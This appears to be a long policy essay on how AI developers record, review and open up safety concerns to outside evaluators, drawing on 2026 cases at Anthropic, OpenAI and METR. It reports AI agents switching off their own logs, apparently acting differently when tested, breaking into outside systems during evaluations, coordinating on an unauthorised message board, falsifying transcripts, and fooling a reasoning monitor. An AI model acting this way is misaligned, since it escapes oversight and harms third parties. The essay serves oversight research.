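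Neither the three state AI laws nor the EU's AI Act has a similar rule. An auditor or attorney general may still raise a concern that nobody wrote down at the time, but it loses its value as evidence. Without a dated record, it is hard to establish when a developer reached the reasonable belief that can start the 72-hour clock in New York and Illinois. If a company claims that it made a misleading statement in good faith, the state will also struggle to prove that the company knew the statement was misleading.

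Objectors before an agency put everything in writing because they can't later make an argument they didn't raise at the time. At an AI company, the record may embarrass the people responsible for keeping it, which would give them a reason to leave things out.

Copying the forfeiture rule into AI law would be a mistake, because outsiders rarely see the evidence early enough to object. It would be more useful to copy agencies' duty to consider and respond to significant public comments on proposed rules, which the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). A developer could answer each specific concern in writing, as OpenAI did with its assessors' recommendations on gpt-oss.

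### One concern over two years

The company, the people and all the numbers in this example are invented. It returns to Model K, the coding agent that switched off the log of its own actions in 12 of 400 test runs in October 2026. On 14 October, a researcher posts a note in the team's chat:

> Half the tasks have file names that look like a benchmark. The model switched off the log once in those 200 runs and 11 times in the other 200. I think it can tell when we are testing it, even when it doesn't write that down. If so, 3% is too low an estimate for real work.

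A colleague replies that nine of the 11 cases came from three tasks in which logging slowed the work, and that all three had ordinary file names. Without those tasks, the counts are 1 in 200 and 2 in 170, which is no real difference. Both explanations fit the data. The team could tell them apart by rerunning the three tasks with benchmark-like names, but it is busy and never does.

The concern could now disappear in three places:

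1. **The chat.** The company deletes messages after 90 days, so the note is gone by mid-January 2027. To prevent this, the researcher could enter it in a register of concerns, with the date, the author and the identifiers of the 400 runs.
2. **The report.** In November 2026 a manager accepts the colleague's explanation and leaves the whole exchange out of the risk report. Because the concern was never in the document, the states' five-year rule does not apply. The full report should mention the disagreement, and the register should record who closed the concern and why.
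3. **The evidence.** In October 2027 the company deletes its year-old test logs and the last copy of version 3 of the model. Anyone who finds the register entry after that can read the concern but cannot test it. An open or disputed concern should automatically stop the deletion of the logs, task files, settings and model version it depends on.

Suppose the record survives all three, and an auditor finds the entry in October 2028. An Illinois audit covers compliance, so the auditor might check only whether the company followed its own procedure for such concerns. This auditor also asks the company to run the three slow tasks ten times each with benchmark-like names. The model switches off the log in one of the 30 runs, compared with nine of 30 in the original test. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

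The researcher was probably right, and the company could have found this out in October 2026 with 30 more runs. The auditor could still have reported an unresolved concern if only the logs and the model had been missing, but would not have known to ask about it if the chat message had been the only record.

### Objections to keeping so much

Company lawyers may reasonably worry that a written concern will become evidence in a lawsuit. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents fully. Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a court may still consider what the report contains.

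A good record can also protect a company. A developer that claims it made a statement in good faith needs to show what it knew, and a record that it investigated a concern and rejected it for sound reasons is strong evidence. Deleting records is legally risky because, under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal court can penalise a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records when it should have expected a lawsuit. But good records don't help a company that recorded a serious concern and then ignored it, so such a company will always have a reason to prefer sparse records.

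The security objection is harder to answer. An archive of dangerous model outputs and known weaknesses in monitoring would be a valuable target for theft. A developer can keep the index of concerns separate from the sensitive material and let reviewers read that material only on the developer's premises, which Illinois allows and Ezell and colleagues also suggest. For a few items, such as a model's workable instructions for making a weapon, it may be better to destroy the output and keep only the score and the grader's notes, although a later reviewer would then have to trust the grader.

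Privacy matters most for logs of customers' conversations. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers have nothing stored unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar default period, which the developer would extend if an investigation needed the logs. The period would be longer from the start for agents doing riskier work, such as making purchases.

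An extension helps only if somebody notices the problem before the logs are deleted. OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare portal breach 54 days after the agent got in, so under a 30-day limit the logs would already have been gone for more than three weeks. The agent was working on an internal evaluation rather than for a customer, so privacy is a weak reason to delete such logs. Developers could keep them for years and still delete customers' conversations much sooner.

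Cost limits how much a company can keep when it has billions of agent runs to store. As a compromise, it could keep every run for a year, then keep only those linked to a concern and a random sample of the rest. A sample of 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs once in every 1,000 runs. It would almost certainly miss a single break-in among billions, so the full year of logs matters most for rare events. In October 2026, OpenAI promised to review agent tests as far back as November 2025, which already required logs that were 11 months old.

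## When the developer reviews its own concern

Even with a complete record of a safety concern, somebody has to decide whether the concern is serious and whether the developer has dealt with it. At AI companies, the developer usually decides. If the developer also raised the concern, this is a self-review.

| | An outsider raises it, the developer judges | The developer raises it, an outsider judges | The developer does both |
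|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Outside assessors criticised OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss | METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic diagnosed its own July 2026 security incidents |
| What must be written down | The concern in the outsider's words, and the developer's answer with reasons | The developer's claim and evidence, and anything the reviewer asked for and did not get | The concern, the evidence, any objections, and who closed it and why |
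| Who decides | The developer | The reviewer decides what to conclude, the developer what to do | The developer |
| Who is told | The outsider, and the public if either side publishes | The reviewer and the company's leaders, then the public after redaction | Managers and perhaps the board; a regulator only if a law requires it |
| What can go unnoticed | Internal evidence that the outsider did not know existed | Whatever the developer did not find or did not hand over | A concern closed for a bad reason, and any mistake that author and judge share |

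### How Anthropic approves a risk report

Anthropic sets out its procedure in section 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy:

1. The company's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff comment on the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models.
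4. After approving the report, they promptly send it, with their decisions and the internal comments, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a separate body that elects a majority of the board.

The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. By then the models in the report are already on sale or in use inside the company, so an objection at step 4 would mean withdrawing a model.

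The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's models add little danger because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. Every company could excuse itself this way, so the extra approval makes sense. But the policy does not define "a major role", and the executives who want to proceed are the first to describe their own reasoning. The board and the trust could dispute that description, since they receive the full report and the staff's comments.

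The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it, which the board approves after consulting the trust. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people build such weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In the August report, Anthropic concluded that its models might significantly help people build such weapons but did not meet the new threshold.

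The revision may well be right, because a team that still needs a rare specialist, even with the model's help, has not overcome the main obstacle. Anthropic also disclosed the change in its public log and in the report. But the company rewrote the test a few months before judging that its model fell below it.

### When outside review becomes compulsory

Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a risk report only if the report meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions.

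Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. For redactions, the judgment of any one of four parties is enough: the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust. Employees who have read the full text can also complain that the public version omits too much. The capability condition has no such safeguard. The policy requires only that "we conclude" a model has crossed the threshold, and under the normal procedure the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether it has.

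Compulsory review is less necessary when a report has no significant redactions, since anyone can criticise it. Oversight is weakest when a report is heavily redacted and the model is just below the threshold, because readers then depend on the company's own measurement of how far below it is, and no outsider is required to check that measurement.

Since April 2026 the trust has been able to close this gap by requesting an external review of any risk report. The trust must also approve the reviewers. The Next Web noted after the August report that the trust had not requested a review. METR's reviews of that report were therefore voluntary on Anthropic's part.

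It is unclear whether external review will be compulsory for the next report, which is due by mid-February 2027. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, it based this on what it expected from future models. If "highly capable" describes only a model that has itself crossed the threshold, the next report might not cover one. But the policy also says the threshold is "intended to reflect" the definition of highly capable models, and it lists external review among the company's plans once the threshold is met. Requiring a review fits the purpose better, because outsiders should be checking a company that expects its research to speed up dramatically. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

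Even a compulsory review starts only after the executives have approved the report. The reviewer receives it within a week of when the board and the trust do, and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic eventually wants the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, which would let them read the criticism first.

### OpenAI's internal review

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Anthropic also reviews models before internal use, but its risk reports are scheduled by date and cover models already in use. A review each time a model is about to gain more users should catch a concern while it is still easy to stop.

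However, Redwood's objection that people who write safety cases tend to think like advocates applies here, so it matters a great deal who judges the case. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so these roles may have changed.

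At both companies, the chief executive has had the final say unless the board steps in. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it publicly acknowledges doing so and the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, requires the company to get approval from its board and trust when it relies heavily on a similar argument.

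Internal review can stop work even at a significant loss to the developer, whereas an outsider who only writes a review cannot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company can now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

### When the EU Code accepts self-evaluation

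The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but it does not require an outsider to do this. Signatories to the Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to testing it themselves, unless one of two exceptions applies.

The first exception is for a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a reference model whose risks the company has good grounds to consider acceptable. The company must show that:

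- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences
- it knows of no difference in the model's design, behaviour or safeguards that would increase the risk.

A model that advances the state of the art will usually fail the test on benchmarks. The exception mainly helps with smaller or cheaper versions of models the company has already assessed.

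The second exception applies when the company has searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A company that uses this exception must account for the added uncertainty of having no outside confirmation when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

In either case the company has to justify the exception in the model report it sends to the AI Office. The company still makes the first judgment, but the regulator sees its reasons and can dispute them. The Code expects outside evaluation by default, whereas Anthropic's policy makes outside review optional until both of its conditions hold. However, an evaluator under the Code tests the model, while a reviewer under Anthropic's policy judges the company's whole argument about risk.

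### METR's two reviews of the August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report, and it had far more evidence for one than for the other. The section on misalignment covers the danger that a model with access to important systems secretly works against its developer. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer thezvi writes that the reviewers had doubts about the method but agreed that the risk was low.

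A review of this kind can find a faulty step in an argument, but is much less likely to find a mistake in the evidence, such as the miscounted survey answer in the February report.

For the section on automated research, METR had the private report and extensive internal data it had gathered for its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, while Anthropic believed they had not.

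Anthropic's threshold is harder to establish than a simple doubling of the expected rate of progress. The current pace must be at least double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. For example, with invented numbers, if models would normally have improved by 10 points a year, but three generations once improved at 12, the threshold would be 24 points a year, not 20. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

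**Evidence for a crossing.** METR calculated a value of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. That is 1.5% below the threshold of two, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty the company admitted in its private report. Anthropic also believed that its models had become a key factor in the faster trend by July, which supports the condition about automation.

Some evidence suggested that the threshold had not been crossed. The central estimate was still below two, and Anthropic suspected that it was too high. The company was also fairly confident that other causes explained the speedup in 2025, so part of the faster trend may not have come from AI. According to Zinner, METR reported that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July.

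On this evidence, Anthropic's answer in August was defensible but overconfident. The low risk is compatible with the possible threshold crossing, because an early warning should come before the danger. AI was mainly speeding up research by assisting people. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish's summary that, in METR's view, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

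The company also had a stake in its own answer. Crossing the threshold would have met the capability condition for compulsory external review and brought forward demanding plans, such as logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats from staff and models. Even an honest company could prefer the reading of 1.97 that avoids these duties.

By autumn there was a stronger case that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that it appeared to have been crossed, after reading her colleagues' assessment. An estimate based on Anthropic's published models had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. On 26 October, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. Zinner found that on 2 November the company added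 that this had already happened. Eight days later it announced that it had met the threshold. METR had published its review in between, but the order of events does not show that the review caused the change.

### The transcripts that Anthropic missed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day, and identified three incidents the next day. In each, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation during an exercise meant to have it find a hidden piece of text. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

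Anthropic announced the three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. Members of Congress wanted to know whether the search was complete. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered earlier questions, including which period and models the runs covered and whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents.

Anthropic's July account of the incidents was incomplete. The company explains in its later assessment that it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and that the agent had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The overlooked runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems. The earliest incident in the July account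 was from April.

Anthropic found the missing transcripts itself, because it had to give METR a complete set and discovered that its own was incomplete. An outside review can therefore improve a company's work before the reviewer reads anything.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that this scan flagged, about 2% of the total. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

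In July the company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make this judgment. When researchers replayed the worst incident and made it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same computer outputs without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

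Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and partly to recklessness. In July, it had also expressed some optimism because the third model stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. In most replays from points in that run, however, the model continued the attack.

The first diagnosis was convenient for Anthropic, because a faulty connection is easier to repair than a model's character. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduces, the company had given Congress a similar explanation, which it later retracted. But Anthropic also ran the experiments that overturned its account and published the result. It attributes the early mistakes to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly, which is plausible, since it published a week after starting the search.

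The assessment also revealed a problem with using AI to review AI. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that everything was simulated also persuaded the monitor. Claude's review of the 9.2 million transcripts might share this weakness. Claude found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew what those looked like.

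### The case for self-review

A developer can review its own concern quickly. Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it began its review, whereas its agreement with METR to investigate the incidents runs for an initial eight weeks. A developer has no good reason to wait for an outside reviewer before switching off a faulty test.

The developer's staff also know where the evidence is and what it means. METR, as quoted by thezvi, believed that the two Anthropic employees it worked with most closely on acceleration were the two best-informed researchers on that question. Without help from such staff, an outsider might take weeks to learn which measurements to distrust. Dangerous model outputs and unrepaired security holes are also easier to keep secret when fewer people see the evidence.

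These are good reasons for the developer to review a concern first, but they don't justify giving it the final say. Moving quickly helped Anthropic contain the problem but probably made its diagnosis worse. Knowledge helps only if the reviewer is willing to look for unwelcome answers. To protect secrets, a confidentiality agreement can bind an outside reviewer as well as an employee. Under a sensible division, the developer could act on a concern at once, but would label its first explanation provisional and keep the concern open until someone else had checked it.

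### Separating authors from judges

That second person can work for the developer, as long as they did not write the assessment and do not depend on its result. In the 2025 pilot on sabotage risk, Anthropic's reviewers were METR and an internal group called the Alignment Stress-Testing team. Both saw evidence that was not in the report and wrote reviews. Both agreed with the report's overall risk level but doubted some of its arguments and evidence, so the internal team evidently felt free to criticise its colleagues.

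A separate internal review team still has the same employer as the authors, and its members often share in the company's success. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers from having any financial interest in the company, which would exclude an employee who holds its stock. An internal team is therefore better at catching mistakes than at resisting pressure from leadership.

Anthropic has also asked Claude to review its assessment of misalignment risk, and the August report includes that review. A model can read the whole document in minutes and may well spot contradictions that tired people miss. But one of the claims under review is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and if that claim were false, Claude's agreement would be worth very little.

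### Recording dissent

Anthropic's policy usefully requires that staff comments go to the board and the trust along with the approved report, so directors can see whether experts objected and compare the objections with the final text. The public can't make that comparison, and would often learn something from even a rough count of how many experts objected. Readers would interpret METR's verdict that a crossing was "plausible" differently if they knew that most of the researchers leaned the other way.

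People should write down their views before they hear what the executives think. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its February survey shows the danger of asking people again after they have heard.

In the invented Model K case, a manager closed a researcher's concern without running the test that would have settled it. With a separate judge and a record of the disagreement, the entry might have read:

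On 14 October 2026, a concern was raised that Model K may recognise tests without writing this down. A member of the audit team who does not work on Model K reviewed the concern and left it open on 21 October, because the data fit both this explanation and the alternative. The reviewer asked for the three slow tasks to be run ten times each under benchmark-like names by 4 November. If the runs are late, the audit team will tell the board's risk committee. The Model K manager considers the runs unnecessary, and her reasons are attached in full.

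The manager can still argue her case, but she can no longer end the inquiry by being busy.

### Internal audit

An internal audit team checks whether a company's controls work. In most large companies its head reports to the board, so that the executives whose work it examines can't suppress its findings. The EU Code asks signatories to make someone responsible for providing the board with assurance that the company's risk assessment is adequate. It suggests the head of internal audit as one possibility.

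Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy. The yearly outside check covers the company's procedures but, by design, not whether its judgments were right, so a company could follow every step, reach a wrong conclusion and still pass.

An internal auditor could do more by testing the evidence itself. For the July search, the simplest test would have been to compare the transcripts with an independent list of test runs, as accountants do with invoices. Billing records for computing, or the logs of the system that launches tests, would show how many runs took place. If these records had listed runs missing from the 141,006, Anthropic could have found the gap before it told the public and Congress about three incidents.

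A second test is to plant known examples. The auditor hides transcripts of simulated break-ins among the real ones and counts how many the search finds. If the search finds all 20 planted transcripts, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of similar cases. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would require finding all of about 300. The planted transcripts have to resemble the incidents that matter, including some in which the model writes throughout that nothing is real. The auditor also has to plant them everywhere the company stores transcripts, because otherwise the test could not reveal that the search had left some locations out.

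## Giving outside reviewers access to the evidence

An outside reviewer can test a developer's conclusions only with the evidence the developer hands over. The two sides usually agree on what will be shared before the review starts, when the developer has some idea of what the evidence contains and the reviewer has very little. There is no standard agreement, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. Companies negotiate terms with each reviewer instead, and the terms of four engagements in 2026 differed a great deal.

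### Four engagements in 2026

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covered the AI agents the companies were using internally in February and March. METR could read the raw reasoning of each company's most capable internal models, and it wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose, but none had the right to approve the public report.

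The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was much more rushed. OpenAI let three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the company's agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

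Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months with some of an employee's access. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised "employee-like access".

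So far Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story that CNA published. But Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator it has named in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public.

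OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table uses the terms of its agreement with Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers.

| | METR's pilot | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August 2026 | From October 2026 | Four months, under an agreement of November 2026 |
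| Reviewers | METR staff | Three researchers | Six METR employees | Six people |
| Subject | Rogue deployments by internal agents at four companies | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour, over dates that OpenAI set | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this |
| Main evidence | Internal models and company information about their use and monitoring | About 1,300 transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; pre-approved staff |
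| Company's power over the report | Could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, but not block the report | Could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms | Can require narrowly defined redactions, but not veto findings | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's other three agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices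 and commitments.

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR published its own proposal, which called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones reports that METR wrote the same month that outsiders who experiment on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic's terms come fairly close to this. Soni reports in *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès* that METR has promised to describe the scope, the terms of access and other limits in its report on Anthropic. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assignment there is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

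### Scope and dates

OpenAI's seven questions for the Hugging Face researchers covered the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. The researchers could therefore describe one week of July in detail but could not establish whether the behaviour was part of a pattern.

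A few weeks earlier, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had listed questions a full investigation should answer. These included whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes. OpenAI's terms excluded the last question.

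A finding is better protected if the agreement sets a minimum scope and lets the reviewer follow the evidence beyond it. The developer then cannot predict how long the review will last or what unrelated problems it will uncover. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. Starting with the narrower investigation is a sensible compromise if the full one follows.

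The agreement should also set a publication date and let the reviewers come back with more questions. Wijk and colleagues were originally supposed to have two days. OpenAI invited them back on 5 August, when they asked how it had assembled the data, and again on 15 August, when it gave them a more complete set of transcripts. They learned only on this third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was usually an agent's name. Return visits take time from the staff who are busiest after an incident, but a report based on the first two days would have contained that mistake and rested on less evidence.

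### Data and models

Each of the three researchers would have had to read about 72 extremely long transcripts a day to get through all 1,300 in six days, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the incident. A model from another company might have been more neutral, but using it could have meant sending OpenAI's transcripts to a competitor. Reviewers could avoid this by running an open-weight model on the developer's machines, though it would probably be less capable.

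Reviewers also need to know how the developer selected the data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments, but Wijk and colleagues analysed only those that had used the message board, so their results provide little evidence about the rest. The agents had also made small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts. Besides the transcripts, the agreement should therefore entitle the reviewer to a separate system's list of all runs, an account of how the developer chose the sample, and records that the agents could not edit. Supplying these takes engineering time and exposes more of the developer's trade secrets.

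A reviewer who can run the model can learn more than one who only has records of it, because they can change one condition at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version of it, and access to its raw reasoning. The Hugging Face researchers could not run the unreleased model that was most involved in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Disabling a model that has just attacked another company makes sense, but it also prevents anyone from testing an explanation of why the model did so. The developer could instead let a reviewer run the model in strict isolation, which would cost money and carry some risk of another escape.

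METR also wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. For more thorough work, it suggests ablation tests, in which the developer retrains a model without part of the training data to find out how that part influenced the behaviour. Retraining probably makes these tests the most expensive item on METR's list, so a developer could reasonably reserve them for the worst incidents.

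### Interviews with staff

Reviewers can use documents and data mostly to answer questions they already know to ask, while employees can point out what is missing. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, METR interviewed key employees and received internal documents and written answers to its questions.

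Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

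The attestation rule is defensible, since an employee can be mistaken and a reviewer can misunderstand. The right to disclose a refusal also makes it harder for OpenAI to hide an embarrassing fact. The approved list is more harmful, because an employee who isn't on it cannot discuss a concern with Apollo in any depth without the company finding out. Staff may be especially wary of this after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute over sensitive information.

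Private interviews, which METR asked for, would protect the finding better. The developer could no longer correct an employee's mistake before the reviewer heard it, but it could still correct the draft. Von Arx says none of the four assessors can read what OpenAI staff tell one another on the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

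### Confidentiality

Developers worry that reviewers will leak secrets, particularly to competitors they also review. Reviewers can reduce this risk by restricting access within their own organisations. METR (2026) lets only the researchers evaluating a non-public model see its outputs, and its staff refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". For each evaluation, METR also makes a secret copy of its software that only the people working on that evaluation can use. These rules let reviewers see more. However, the developer still has to trust the reviewer to enforce them, and METR's other staff are less able to check the work.

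Anthropic, OpenAI and their evaluators have also discussed stricter measures, according to Reuters. One would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The drawback for the public would mostly be some lost efficiency, because there are few qualified evaluators. Another would have company employees watch embedded teams as they work. This would do more harm, because a reviewer cannot interview an employee privately with one of that employee's colleagues in the room.

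Technology can sometimes replace trust between developers and reviewers. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes how AVERI, an auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini without seeing the model's weights or letting Google see the questions. The two sides first approved the code for the test, and a hardware check confirmed that the approved code was running. The encrypted questions and the weights then went into an enclave, an isolated part of Google's hardware, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This kept Google from preparing its model for the questions and AVERI from leaking the weights. The public learned that the method worked but not how safe Gemini was, because AVERI gave the results to Google in confidence.

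### Publication and withdrawal

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. Readers of such a report know that the company found it acceptable, but not what any earlier draft contained.

Two people told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

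Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Most of what a reviewer learns inside a company is confidential, so a clause like this can give the company a veto over publication, even if the contract doesn't call it one.

It is safer to give the developer a fixed period to correct errors and redact on agreed grounds, after which the reviewer publishes whether or not the developer agrees with the conclusions. METR did something similar in the pilot when it sent the companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to ask for approval. The developer then cannot block conclusions it may think are wrong, even if they come out just before it sells shares to the public.

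Even small limits on quotation can weaken a report. The Hugging Face researchers' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase, so readers can at least tell which words are the agents' own.

METR let the pilot's participants withdraw silently. It would be better to name the participants at the start and let the reviewer disclose who leaves and when. Leaving would then look bad, so a cautious company might refuse to join. That was a good reason to allow silent exits from a first pilot, but a weaker one now that several companies have publicly pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reviewers should also be able to resign and explain why, because otherwise a company could keep advertising a review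 its reviewers no longer believed in.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Most of its income comes from other donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the EU AI Office. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which was worth about $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation.

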